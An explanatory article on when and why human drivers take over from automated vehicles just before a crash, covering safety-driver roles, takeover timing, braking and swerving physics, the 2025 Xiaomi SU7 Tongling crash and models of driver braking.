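# Human takeover in the last seconds before an automated vehicle crashes

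## The person at the wheel and the steps of a takeover

An automated vehicle is one in which a computer steers, accelerates and brakes for part or all of a trip. Many such vehicles still carry a person who can drive, and engineers call the change from automated to human control a takeover. Most takeovers are routine, as when the driver wants to leave the motorway or loses patience with a car that has slowed for no reason. A few happen in the last second or two before a crash. These are hard because the car is still driving when the person reaches for the controls. It may be about to brake, it may already be braking, or its software may have missed the hazard.

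The person in the seat can't know which of these is true, so they can't know whether acting will help. The answer is uncertain even afterwards. At Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, engineers take the recordings from a test car whose human driver switched off the automation, run them through the driving software again and simulate the next few seconds as if the driver had not intervened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes the method, which requires models of how other road users would have reacted, and calls such simulations "informative, but not definitive".

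People sometimes grab the controls in the last seconds before a crash, in some cases too late to matter. Why they do it, and whether fear of blame or legal liability plays a part, is a separate question from whether the takeover prevents the crash, makes it less severe or causes it, because a person can act with good intentions and still make things worse.

### Three roles

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels, three of which matter here. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. A Level 3 system drives under set conditions without anyone watching it, but may ask the person to take over. A Level 4 system also drives under set conditions, but needs no human to take over. The levels describe the system rather than the person in the car, so a car meant for Level 4 may still have a trained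 employee at the wheel until its developer trusts it to drive alone.

That employee is the safety driver, whom companies also call a test driver or vehicle operator. Schwall and colleagues write that Waymo's operators watch the traffic and the car's handling of it, and must be ready to take control whenever a conflict threatens safety. Until then, they do not navigate, plan a path or work the controls. Only a tiny fraction of their disengagements (the moments at which automated driving switches off) have to do with safety. Waymo counts disengagements for any reason, while some California rules cover only certain safety-relevant ones, so a raw total is a poor guide to how often a crash was near.

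The private driver of a Level 2 car has much the same task without the training or the pay. Tesla warns in its *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) that Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which was approved in the Netherlands in April 2026, needs active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. The driver must watch the road the whole time and intervene whenever the car does the wrong thing or fails to act when it should. Much of this intervening is routine too. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. They excluded those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at something like a red light, and those they could not interpret. That left 6,206, a little over a third. The recordings come from cars running openpilot, an add-on driving and logging system,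 and many were provided by volunteers, who are probably keener on the technology than the average owner.

The user of a Level 3 system is allowed to look away from the road. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, gives watching videos as an example of what the user might be doing. When the system meets a situation beyond its limits, it issues a takeover request, which British law calls a transition demand, and may begin to slow the vehicle. The user then has a time budget, the interval from the request to the collision or system limit, in which to start driving. This user's duty is to notice the request and respond to it, while the other two have to watch the road themselves.

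Real services do not always fit these categories. In July 2025, according to regulators' statements in ABC7 News' *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*, Tesla could test autonomous vehicles in California with a safety driver present, but could carry the public only in a non-autonomous car with a driver. The News Wheel's *Tesla Is Not Running a Robotaxi Service in California* adds that Tesla acknowledged in a February 2026 filing that it relied on human drivers in the car and on remote operators in both Austin and the Bay Area. A paid driver in the Bay Area service does work close to a safety driver's, although the state treats the car as an ordinary one. An employee who spends the shift expecting trouble and an owner driving home from work could easily respond differently to the same hazard, so evidence about one group may not apply to the other, and the service's label does not show which kind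 of driver is at the wheel.

### Human monitors in late 2026

London has a clear recent example of a robotaxi with a human monitor. On 3 September 2026, Uber and the British company Wayve began what Wayve (2026) calls "supervised autonomous rides" in electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es. CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026) put the fleet at 15 cars. Uber describes the person on board as a trained private hire driver licensed by Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The driver sits behind the wheel and can take over by steering, braking or accelerating with the ordinary controls. According to The Next Web's *Uber and Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*, the authority approved the cars as private hire vehicles, not as automated ones, and running them without a driver requires a separate permit that neither company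 had at launch.

Elsewhere, robotaxi services are phasing out the human monitor. Motional, a Hyundai-owned company, joined Uber's app in Las Vegas in March 2026 with a human behind the wheel (Modern Robotics, *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas*, 2026). It began fully driverless service there on 2 December (Modern Robotics, 2026; Broderick, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, 2026). By March 2026 Waymo had, by its own count, covered 220 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to Smart Cities Dive. For testing, however, an undated paper for the California State Assembly lists 36 companies with permits to test with a driver and only six with permits to test without one.

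Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, kept changing the monitor's controls and went through nearly every arrangement in little more than a year. At the launch in 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car but not steer it. Within days, a monitor had to intervene when a robotaxi was turning into a space that a UPS truck was backing into. The monitor tapped a "Stop in Lane" button on the touchscreen and avoided the crash, Futurism reported. To drive the car, however, the monitor had to get out and move to the driver's seat, often with the car stopped in the middle of the road, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else*. Electrek (2025), an electric-vehicle news site, called the seating "purely for optics" and argued that it made the service less safe, since a person in the driver's seat has more ways to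 correct an error. That seems right for any hazard that requires steering or moving out of the way, though stopping was enough to avoid the UPS truck.

Tesla later moved the monitor to the driver's seat as the service expanded onto highways. Electrek's *Tesla moves 'Robotaxi' safety monitor from passenger to driver's seat* suggests that regulation may have been the main reason. In January 2026, some robotaxis ran with no monitor inside and a car full of monitors following behind (The Drive, 2026). By August the fleet appeared to be running unsupervised (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). In September Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, began carrying passengers in Austin (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout*). Its riders have a Stop button in the ceiling, which requests an immediate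 pull-over and connects them to support staff (Tesla, *Cybercab Rider Guide*). Pressing it is not a takeover in any useful sense, because the car still does the driving.

### From noticing to control

When a person has access to the controls, an emergency takeover has roughly seven steps: noticing, understanding, choosing, moving, the first input, disengagement and effective control. The steps overlap, and a frightened person may combine several of them.

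The first step in a takeover is noticing the danger. When a car is closing on the vehicle ahead, an important cue is looming, which Wang and Zhou measure as the closing speed divided by the remaining gap. A car that closes at 10 metres per second on a vehicle 25 metres ahead has a looming value of 0.4 per second. The inverse is the time-to-collision, 2.5 seconds, assuming neither speed changes. Earlier research that Wang and Zhou review found that a build-up of such evidence describes when drivers start braking better than any fixed reaction time does.

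The person then has to understand the situation, and a supervisor has to predict what the car will do as well as what the traffic will do. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers by private drivers. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In 97 of those, that vehicle was plainly visible on the video but was missing from the car's logged data, appeared there late or was inconsistent with it. The recordings do not show which component was at fault. For a moment, a car that has failed to register the vehicle ahead can feel the same to the driver as one that is about to brake for it.

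The person then chooses whether to brake, steer, accelerate, cancel the system or leave it alone. In a mild hypothetical case from Schwall and colleagues, the car slows for a pedestrian near a crossing, and the operator judges that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and resumes speed. In an emergency, the person also compares their own plan with the car's, but can see little of the car's plan and has almost no time. Leaving the system alone is still an option, though it is easy to overlook because a record made up only of takeovers omits every occasion on which somebody considered taking over and decided not to.

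Next, the driver's hands or feet move. Liang and colleagues separate physical readiness, such as putting the hands back on the wheel, from the first conscious input, which researchers usually mark as the moment the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal passes 10% of its travel. Some of the studies they review found that the time to reach readiness hardly changes between situations, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. If so, a hand on the wheel is weak evidence that the driver has made any decision.

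The driver's first input and the system's disengagement are separate moments that are easily confused. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act while the system was still on. The median gap is only 0.08 seconds, and which comes first depends partly on how the manufacturer has set up the system. Braking commonly switches the assistance off. Pressing the accelerator may switch it off or only override it, in which case the driver is speeding up the car while the system still registers as engaged. Cancelling with a button or stalk can end automated driving without any steering or pedal input. A crash record that shows only that the automation was off at impact therefore does not establish when the driver first acted or what the car was doing at that moment.

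The last step is effective control, when the person's input has changed the car's motion enough to matter. This can take time. In 78.5% of the 2,031 cases Wang and Zhou studied in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at disengagement, the time-to-collision fell lower in the next five seconds than at any point in the five seconds before. Across all takeovers that involved braking, the average time-to-collision curve reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Part of the reason is that, with closing speed *c* and gap *s*, time-to-collision stops falling only once the car is slowing, relative to the vehicle ahead, at more than *c*²/*s*. In the example above that is 4 metres per second squared, which is firm braking, and both the driver's foot and the brakes need time to reach it. These figures do not show that the drivers made matters worse, because a car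 that is closing on another tends to get closer for a moment whoever is in control, and nobody knows how these approaches would have gone with the system left on.

### Requested and self-started takeovers

A person may take over in response to a signal from the car (a requested takeover) or without any signal (a self-started takeover). The steps are much the same, but a request alerts the person that something is wrong and leaves little doubt about whether to act. The person still has to work out how to act and do it in time.

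A request also gives researchers a starting point for measuring how quickly the driver responds. Liang and colleagues define takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input. Most laboratory work, much of it in driving simulators, measures this interval, and the averages range from under a second to almost twenty seconds. When a driver takes over without a request, there is no such starting point. Wang and Zhou had to count backwards from the logged disengagement, so they could measure how long before the switch-off the driver acted, but not how long the driver took to react to the hazard.

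Safety drivers mostly start takeovers themselves, without a warning from the car, and private drivers of Level 2 cars often do too. The best-studied takeovers follow a warning, but those without one matter more for a test vehicle about to crash. Laboratory times are a fair guide to how fast people can get their hands and feet to the controls after a warning, but a much poorer guide to whether and when someone will decide, without a warning, that the car has made a mistake.

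Wang and Zhou offer some evidence on what prompts private drivers to take over. They fitted a simple model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then applied it to the assisted driving beforehand to see where the car was closing in faster than a human driver would have allowed. Of 1,887 such approaches, 308 ended in disengagement. For every extra 0.01 per second of looming beyond what the model predicted, the odds of disengagement in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher. This suggests that people step in when the car does not brake as they would have. That conclusion is tentative because the extra looming improved the prediction of takeovers only modestly, and the model represents an average driver, not what any particular person at the wheel expected.

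## When a collision can still be avoided

A driver who takes over with an obstacle ahead can try to stop short of it or steer around it. Each manoeuvre needs a minimum distance to work. A car that is closer than both distances will hit the obstacle unless the obstacle moves, and the driver can then change only how hard the car hits and with which part.

### Stopping and swerving

The distance a car needs to stop is

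*v*·*t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

where *v* is the speed in metres per second, *t* the reaction time in seconds and *a* the deceleration in metres per second squared. The first term is the ground the car covers before the brakes bite. The second is the braking itself: a car that slows steadily takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop and averages half its initial speed on the way. Doubling the speed doubles the first term and quadruples the second. If the obstacle is a vehicle moving steadily in the same direction, the closing speed takes the place of *v*, and the result is the gap the driver needs.

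Moving sideways by *y* metres takes √(2*y*/*a*) seconds, where *a* is now the sideways acceleration (from *y* = ½*at*²). This time does not depend on the car's speed, so the distance covered during the swerve grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with the square of speed. At high speed, steering can therefore avoid a collision when it is too late to brake. The table compares steering and braking for a driver who has already reacted, assuming hard braking on a dry road (8 m/s²) and a brisk swerve (5 m/s²) across a lane's width of 3.5 metres.

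| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to swerve 3.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4 m | 10 m |
| 50 km/h | 12 m | 16 m |
| 80 km/h | 31 m | 26 m |
| 116 km/h | 65 m | 38 m |

On these figures the two distances are equal at about 68 km/h. At town speeds, a driver who is too close to stop is also too close to swerve a full lane. At 116 km/h the last point for braking is 2.0 seconds from the obstacle and the last point for steering is 1.2 seconds, so for 0.8 seconds the driver can still steer round the obstacle but can no longer stop. If the obstacle blocks only the edge of the lane and swerving one metre is enough, the last point for steering moves closer, to about 20 metres from the obstacle. A reaction time of one second adds 32 metres to every distance at that speed.

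The formula overstates the benefit of steering. A car that has just shifted 3.5 metres to the side is still moving sideways at about 6 metres per second, and the driver has to straighten it before it leaves the road or meets traffic in the next lane. A driver who looked up a second ago hasn't checked that lane. Tyres also share their grip between turning and braking. If they can manage 8 m/s² in total and the swerve uses 5 m/s², about 6 m/s² is left for braking. Braking too late to avoid the collision still lowers the impact speed, whereas a failed swerve may barely slow the car and may turn its side, which has less structure to absorb a blow, towards the obstacle.

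### Why a short time-to-collision proves little

Time-to-collision assumes constant speeds, so it measures only how soon the car will hit if nobody does anything. Whether a driver could still avoid the crash depends on other things, above all the closing speed.

Braking can prevent a collision only if it starts before the time-to-collision falls below *c*/(2*a*), where *c* is the closing speed and *a* is the deceleration. A car closing at 5 metres per second on a slower vehicle 5 metres ahead is one second from a collision, but once the driver is braking, it needs less than 2 metres to match the other vehicle's speed, and its limit is 0.3 seconds. A car heading for a concrete wall at 116 km/h from 32 metres away is also one second from a collision, but it needs 65 metres to stop, and its limit is 2.0 seconds. A collision may still be avoidable after the limit for braking if the driver steers,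 or if a vehicle ahead speeds up or turns off.

Time-to-collision can keep falling after a driver brakes, even when the braking is hard enough to prevent a crash. To avoid a vehicle that keeps a steady speed, a driver closing at speed *c* with a gap of *s* must slow at *c*²/(2*s*), which is half the deceleration needed to stop the time-to-collision from falling. In the earlier example of a car closing at 10 metres per second on a vehicle 25 metres ahead, the driver must slow at 2 m/s² to avoid a crash and at 4 m/s² to stop the time-to-collision from falling. A driver who brakes at 3 m/s² will see it fall for another second and still finish with 8 metres to spare. The measure can also understate danger, since a car following two metres behind another at the same speed has no finite time-to-collision.

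### The Tongling crash

Late in the evening of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway near Tongling, in the Chinese province of Anhui, and caught fire. The driver, a private motorist, and her two passengers died. All three were students. The car was using Xiaomi's Level 2 system, Navigate on Autopilot (NOA). Roadworks had closed the car's side of the road and diverted traffic into the opposite lanes.

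Three days later Xiaomi published a log of the drive. Zhu, in *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead*, reproduces it:

| Time | Entry in the log |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | NOA on, 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | Warning to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | "Obstacle ahead" warning; car begins to slow |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes control, steering 22.06° left, brake pedal at 31% |
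| 22:44:26 | Steering 1.06° right, brake pedal at 38% |
| 22:44:26–28 | Impact, at an estimated 97 km/h |

The log does not show whether she could have stopped. From 116 km/h, full braking at 8 m/s² takes about 65 metres, or 97 metres if the driver takes one second to react, which is roughly how long she needed. Impact came between two and four seconds after the warning. If the speed fell steadily from 116 to 97 km/h, the car covered about 30 metres in each of those seconds, so the barrier was between 60 and 120 metres away when the warning sounded. No driver could have stopped within 60 metres, but with 120 metres, a driver who braked fully after one second would have stopped with more than 20 metres left. The log gives times only to the whole second, which widens the range a little more.

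*三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025), a Chinese newspaper page about the crash, gives a shorter distance, with the warning coming about 64 metres from the obstacle. At that distance, even a driver who reacted instantly would just have failed to stop in time. But a car at 116 km/h also travels about 64 metres in two seconds, so someone may have calculated the figure from the shortest warning time consistent with the log.

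The choice of 8 m/s² also matters. Xiaomi had advertised that the standard SU7 could stop from 100 km/h in 35.5 metres, according to 南方都市报 (Southern Metropolis Daily) in *小米SU7事故后* (2025), which implies a deceleration of about 10.9 m/s². At that rate, the car at Tongling would have needed 48 metres to stop, or 80 with the one-second reaction time. Zhang Xiang, the secretary-general of an industry association, told the same newspaper that proper emergency braking should stop a car within 30 to 40 metres and that this car's performance was plainly not good enough. That distance is reasonable for a stop from 100 km/h, but stopping within it from 116 km/h would take between 13 and 17 m/s², which is more than ordinary road tyres can deliver.

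The car slowed from 116 to 97 km/h before it hit. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, and (97/116)² is 0.70, so the car had lost about 30% of its energy. Had the driver taken the same one second to react and then braked at 8 m/s², she would have hit a barrier 60 metres from the warning at about 88 km/h, with 43% of the energy gone. With the barrier 80 metres away, the impact would have been at about 60 km/h, with nearly three-quarters of the energy gone. These estimates ignore the slowing that the car itself had begun and the grip used by her steering, but they show that a little more distance makes braking much more effective.

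Zhu Xichan, a professor of automotive engineering at Tongji University, made much the same criticism from the log alone. He said in *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* that the driver had cancelled the system and turned the wheel sharply but had pressed the brake only about 30% of the way, so the car slowed too little. However, the log records the pedal's position, and the braking force may not have been proportional to it. Zhu also thought the warning came too late to give her enough time. He said the car hit the barrier with its side, which, if correct, shows the danger of swerving late.

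A late takeover may therefore mitigate a crash that it can't prevent, and firm braking is the safest way to do that. At Tongling the mitigation was far too small. An industry source in *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸*, discussing whether doors unlock after a crash, said that current standards are based on impacts at 50 km/h. A car at 97 km/h carries nearly four times as much energy as one at 50 km/h, while a car at 60 km/h carries less than one and a half times as much. Neither the driver nor the car can be credited with all of the 30% reduction. NOA had begun to brake before she touched the pedal, but nobody outside the investigation knows how hard, and only a counterfactual simulation with the full data could estimate what it would have done if she hadn't intervened.

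Automatic emergency braking, a separate system that acts when a crash is imminent, did not help at Tongling either. TechNode reports that Xiaomi's version could brake for a stationary vehicle at night at up to 120 km/h, but did not respond to cones, barriers or guardrails. China will require automatic emergency braking on light vehicles from 2028, according to EVMagz. That rule would have helped at Tongling only if it had required the car to brake for a concrete barrier.

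### Xiaomi's data and China's new rules

Every figure in the log comes from Xiaomi. According to *Xiaomi's Stock Slides After Chinese Tech Giant Shares Initial Details* (Xu, 2025), the company gave its vehicle data and system logs to the authorities on 31 March and published its summary the next day. It had not yet had access to the wreck. Zhang Xiang objected that a carmaker in this position is both player and referee, because it can choose what to disclose and the public can't check details such as whether the system had fully released the controls. Nothing suggests that Xiaomi altered the numbers, but its summary gives one reading per second and omits the deceleration and the distance to the barrier, which an investigator would want.

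Tongling's authorities set up a special team to investigate the crash, according to Shen's *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*. The police had announced no findings by 7 April 2025, according to 上观新闻's *我曾信任系统,直到它操控着车撞向石墩* (2025), and no official finding on the cause appears to have become public since. Caixin's *Fatal Xiaomi EV Crash Raises Questions Over Door Handle Safety* (2026) discusses forensic results, but these concern a different SU7 crash, in October 2025. Some later coverage treats the cause as settled. In *China Opens Draft Safety Standards for L2 Driver Assistance to Public Consultation*, Ge (2025) blames the driver for misusing the system, without citing any investigation.

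A recall came closer to an official statement about the car. Xiaomi filed a plan with China's market regulator to update the software of 116,887 standard SU7s over the air. According to Jiemian News' *Xiaomi recalls 116,887 SU7 EVs over highway assist safety risk*, the highway assistance might, in rare extreme situations, fail to recognise a hazard, warn of it or handle it adequately, which raised the risk of a collision if the driver didn't step in. People suspected this kind of failure at Tongling, but the article doesn't mention the crash.

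A simpler response came within days, when expressway signs in Anhui and neighbouring provinces carried instructions to switch off driver assistance before roadworks, as the news weekly 中国新闻周刊 (2025) reported. Drivers who do this take over with plenty of time instead of in the last two seconds.

China has since adopted a mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, GB 47955-2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The industry ministry began work on it in 2024, before the crash, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* (2026). The crash added public pressure, and the drafts that followed addressed several of its features. Zhu Xichan had argued that a system should refuse to work for a driver who ignores repeated warnings. Li's *Draft standards for driver assistance tech a milestone* (2025) reports that the September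 2025 draft required cars to detect when hands leave the wheel or eyes leave the road, and to disable the system for at least 30 minutes after repeated lapses. By April 2026 the proposed tests included construction zones, according to *China Proposes Tougher L2 Safety Rules and Globalizes L3 Data Recording Standard* (2026) by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards.

According to *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released* (Li, 2026), the final standard covers system functions, data recording, the driver interface, user training, and tests on tracks and public roads. That summary does not give the length of any lock-out, so the final standard may or may not keep the 30 minutes.

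Data recording would do the most to resolve a future case like Tongling, but it may come late. Under the September draft's timetable, as set out in SESEC (2025), newly approved models would have had until 2028 to comply with the data-recording requirements, and models already approved until 2029. Meanwhile, in September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance that lets a court order manufacturers to hand over true and complete driver-assistance records when it needs them to find the cause of a crash, according to the online guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). This addresses part of Zhang Xiang's complaint, but only for crashes that reach a court.

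### What "unavoidable" means

Whether the driver could have avoided the Tongling crash depends on the point from which the time is counted. When she took control, one to three seconds remained, and she could have stopped only if the actual time was close to three. Counting from the warning, she could perhaps have avoided the crash. But the roadworks were there long before the warning, and a Level 2 driver has to watch the road the whole time. Zhang Kangkang, who holds a doctorate from Tsinghua University's automotive department, told 南方都市报 that a driver who was not speeding and took over in good time should have managed the diversion, though two seconds might not have been enough. He added that at Level 2 the driver remains responsible however short the warning is. The log doesn't show what she could see of the closure, or from how far away.

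Robotaxi companies face the same question about their software. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman (2026), an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, examines two crashes from January 2026. In one, a Zoox robotaxi struck a car door that a driver had just opened. Zoox said that its vehicle had tried to avoid the door "but contact was unavoidable". In the other, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, at drop-off time, causing minor injuries. Waymo stressed that the child had entered the road suddenly.

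The companies have a reasonable argument, because nobody can react to a child they can't see, and once the child appears the physics is the same for any driver. Waymo compares its cars with a model of an unimpaired human whose eyes are always on the conflict. It said that such a person would have taken longer to react and would probably have hit the child at a higher speed. This is a useful claim about mitigation. The method also lets engineers apply the same test to every crash, which is harder with a vaguer standard such as "a careful driver".

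Koopman objects that the model starts timing when the child comes into view. A careful driver outside a school in the morning, with other children about, a crossing guard and double-parked cars, would already have slowed down. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given where it was. Koopman admits he doesn't know how far either car had adapted to its surroundings. He assumes the companies would have said so if their cars had, which is reasonable but isn't evidence that they hadn't.

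Suppose a child steps out 12 metres ahead of a car doing 40 km/h. A driver who takes a second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² hits the child at about 38 km/h. A computer that reacts in 0.3 seconds stops with a metre to spare, which is the companies' point. But at 25 km/h, the human driver would also stop, with two metres to spare. So a crash can be unavoidable once the hazard appears, yet easily avoidable ten seconds earlier. A company that reports only whether the crash was avoidable after the hazard appeared leaves out the part of driving that involves anticipating hazards.

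For a driver, expecting trouble also means preparing to take over. 上观新闻 describes Kang Lin, a professional tester of driver-assistance systems, riding at 90 km/h on an elevated road out of Shanghai. He saw a "slow" sign whose lettering had mostly fallen off, leaving a ring of flashing red lights. He guessed that the car might mistake it for a red traffic light and put his foot over the accelerator. When the car braked hard, he pressed the pedal almost at once and may have prevented a rear-end collision. He could react that quickly because he had prepared well before the car braked. Few private drivers know a system's weaknesses as well as he did, and one who doesn't may have only the last second to react.

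## Why people grab the controls when it is too late

Safety drivers often describe what they do in the last second before a crash as instinct. For *Work with AI and Work for AI*, Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 safety drivers from eight Chinese companies, who said they would instinctively take over before a crash even if it saved nothing. "I'll take over even if I can't save it," one said. But "instinct" could mean several things, which would not all lead to the same behaviour.

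A late takeover may be a startle, the reflex that follows a bang or a flash. A startle begins within about a tenth of a second and tenses the neck, shoulders and arms, whatever the danger is. If startle explains late takeovers, they should follow sudden events such as an alarm, look similar across hazards, and often be just a jerk at the wheel.

A late grab for the controls could also be a practised driving response. Anyone who has driven for years has braked thousands of times for something growing larger in the windscreen. If so, private drivers and safety drivers should behave alike, and when they act should depend on how fast the object ahead appears to grow.

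People may also grab the controls because they were trained to. Companies teach safety drivers to intervene, while the owner of a Level 2 car gets little more than a warning in the manual. If training is the reason, safety drivers should grab the controls more readily than owners do, and safety drivers at strict companies should do so most readily.

Finally, a person may decide that taking over is worth it. A deliberate choice takes time and should depend on what the person knows, so someone who can tell that the car is already braking as hard as it can would probably leave the controls alone.

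Startle is probably only a small part of why people grab the controls late. Most road hazards develop over several seconds, so they are unlikely to trigger a reflex. In *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025), 64 drivers in a simulator faced an oncoming car that entered their lane. Their first reaction, usually lifting the foot off the accelerator, came at much the same time whatever path the other car took. The paper calls this reaction "reflexive", a preparation that comes before the driver has assessed the situation. The steering and braking that followed did depend on the other car's path, so the response as a whole was not a reflex. An alarm in a quiet car may still startle someone into tugging the wheel. At Tongling, the driver took about a second to respond to the warning, which is slow for a startle, though the log is too coarse to rule one out.

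### From a growing image to a braking foot

The practised response has the best evidence behind it, nearly all of it from people driving ordinary vehicles.

An object of width *W* at distance *s* fills an angle of about *W*/*s* in the driver's view. If the gap is closing at speed *c*, that angle grows at a rate of *Wc*/*s*². Dividing the growth by the angle gives *c*/*s*, the looming value from the earlier example. The width has dropped out, so a driver can sense looming without knowing how big the object is, how far away it is or how fast it is approaching. These are the figures for a car 1.8 metres wide when the gap closes at 10 metres per second:

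| Gap | Time-to-collision | Angle the car fills | Looming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 10 s | 1.0° | 0.1 per second |
| 50 m | 5 s | 2.1° | 0.2 per second |
| 25 m | 2.5 s | 4.1° | 0.4 per second |
| 10 m | 1 s | 10.3° | 1.0 per second |

The image of the obstacle ahead takes five seconds to double in size, then two and a half seconds to double again, and in the last second it grows to fill the windscreen.

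According to the theory of evidence accumulation, the brain keeps a running total of noisy evidence that braking is necessary, and the driver brakes when the total reaches a threshold. Looming and brake lights ahead add to the total. A turn signal on the car in front subtracts from it, because that car will probably soon be out of the way. Weak looming adds almost nothing. Moderate looming adds slowly, so noise greatly affects when the driver brakes. Strong looming takes the total over the threshold almost at once.

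Suppose, for simplicity, that there is no noise, looming is the only evidence, the closing speed stays constant, and the driver looks up *T* seconds before the collision. After *t* seconds, the accumulated evidence is the sum of 1/(*T* − *t*) over the time elapsed, or ln(*T*/(*T* − *t*)). If the threshold is 0.2 (an illustrative value), the driver decides to brake after 18% of the remaining time. That is 0.9 seconds for a driver who looks up with five seconds left, and 0.18 seconds for one who looks up with one second left. Moving the foot then adds a little more time.

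This sum doesn't depend on whether braking will work. A car heading for a stationary lorry at 108 km/h must start braking at 8 m/s² at least 1.9 seconds before impact to stop in time. A driver who looks up with one second left can't stop, but reaches the threshold faster than one who looks up earlier. Braking would still reduce the impact speed to about 81 km/h if the foot moved instantly. With a third of a second left, the same process still sends the foot towards the pedal, but it arrives at about the moment of impact.

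Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, studied this timing in videos of real rear-end crashes and near-crashes involving cars, lorries and buses. After exclusions, they had 99 crashes and 224 near-crashes. They estimated looming from the width of the vehicle ahead in the video and used the deceleration to work out when each driver began to brake.

How quickly drivers braked depended on whether they were already looking ahead when looming reached 0.2 per second, which at steady speeds is five seconds from collision. In 142 events the driver looked back at the road only after looming had passed that value. All but one of these drivers braked within a second, after 0.42 seconds on average, and in the car crashes and near-crashes they braked sooner when looming was stronger. In another 122 events the driver was already looking ahead when looming reached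 0.2. Of these drivers, 80 braked within the next second, 20 had already braked, and 22 took longer. Brake lights explained little of this, since they were on the whole time in most of the events.

The recordings include only crashes and near-crashes, so drivers who reacted earlier and slowed down gently are missing from the sample. Markkula and colleagues accept that this may have shifted the results somewhat, but point out that it doesn't explain why so many drivers braked just after looming passed 0.2. They also used their figures to predict average reaction times in four simulator studies, where this kind of selection could not occur, and the predictions accounted for 73% of the variation. Together, these points are good evidence for the pattern but weaker evidence for the exact value of 0.2.

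The researchers also tested whether drivers take speed into account when they start braking. Drivers would need to do so to judge whether braking could still prevent the crash, because the deceleration needed to avoid a stationary object is looming multiplied by half the car's speed. But looming multiplied by speed predicted the start of braking less well than looming alone, and the spread of braking times around the threshold grew from 0.77 to 0.98 seconds. The researchers tentatively conclude that drivers leave their own speed out of the decision in critical situations, although they seem to use it in routine driving. If so, when it may be too late to brake, drivers don't use the information they would need to recognize that.

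Later tests support the general idea better than any particular version of it. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply accumulation models to traffic. Among these, Xue and colleagues (2018) found that accumulation fitted braking times better than a fixed looming threshold did, though a purely statistical regression fitted better still. Durrani and Lee's (2023) accumulation model predicted response times held back from the fitting better than a standard threshold model did. Svärd and colleagues' (2021) model fitted real crashes and near-crashes better when looming counted a little while the driver was glancing away, which may help explain how people can brake within half a second of looking up.

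Markkula's original 2014 model braked too early behind stationary vehicles, and a hand-tuned 2017 model braked later than real drivers did in near-crashes. Most of the publications did not test their models on new data, and at least one of the reviewers had co-written 23 of the 28. The review also left out takeovers from automation. McDonald and colleagues (2019), whom Wang and Zhou cite, concluded that drivers respond to takeovers much as they do to emergencies in manual driving.

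### Braking, steering and doing nothing

Braking is by far the most common response when the danger is a vehicle ahead in the same lane. Of the 323 drivers in the recordings that Markkula and colleagues analysed, 309 braked, with or without steering, four only steered, and ten did nothing. All ten of those crashed, but about 90% of the drivers who crashed had braked. Before a rear-end crash, then, ordinary drivers who see the danger usually try to avoid it, but too late. These figures exclude 11 events in which the driver's eyes were still off the road at the critical moment.

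Studies that reconstruct crashes are much less consistent. Johnson and colleagues cite one in which 32% of drivers made some evasive response and another in which all of them did, and they attribute the difference mostly to data quality. A recorder in the car will pick up a late tap on the brake that leaves little trace at the scene.

Drivers seem to steer less than they should. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) summarises a 1994 review, which found that drivers were reluctant to steer in emergencies even though steering, alone or with braking, was the better way to avoid the obstacle. They steered more at higher speeds and shorter distances, which is roughly when swerving works better than braking. In *Understanding Driver Cognition and Decision-Making Behaviors in High-Risk Scenarios* (2025), which models drivers' reactions to a car ahead braking hard, drivers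 braked and steered sooner as speed rose, and the change was larger for braking.

Whether drivers brake or steer as time runs out depends on the kind of conflict. In an experiment by Lechner and Malaterre (1991), which Johnson and colleagues describe, a car pulled out from a side road and stopped in the driver's path, 2.0 to 2.8 seconds away. Drivers with more time tended to brake, or to brake and then steer behind the car. Those with less time tended to swerve in front of it without braking. About 80% of them hit it. But in recordings of real rear-end conflicts, Sarkar and colleagues (2021) found that drivers preferred braking when little time remained.

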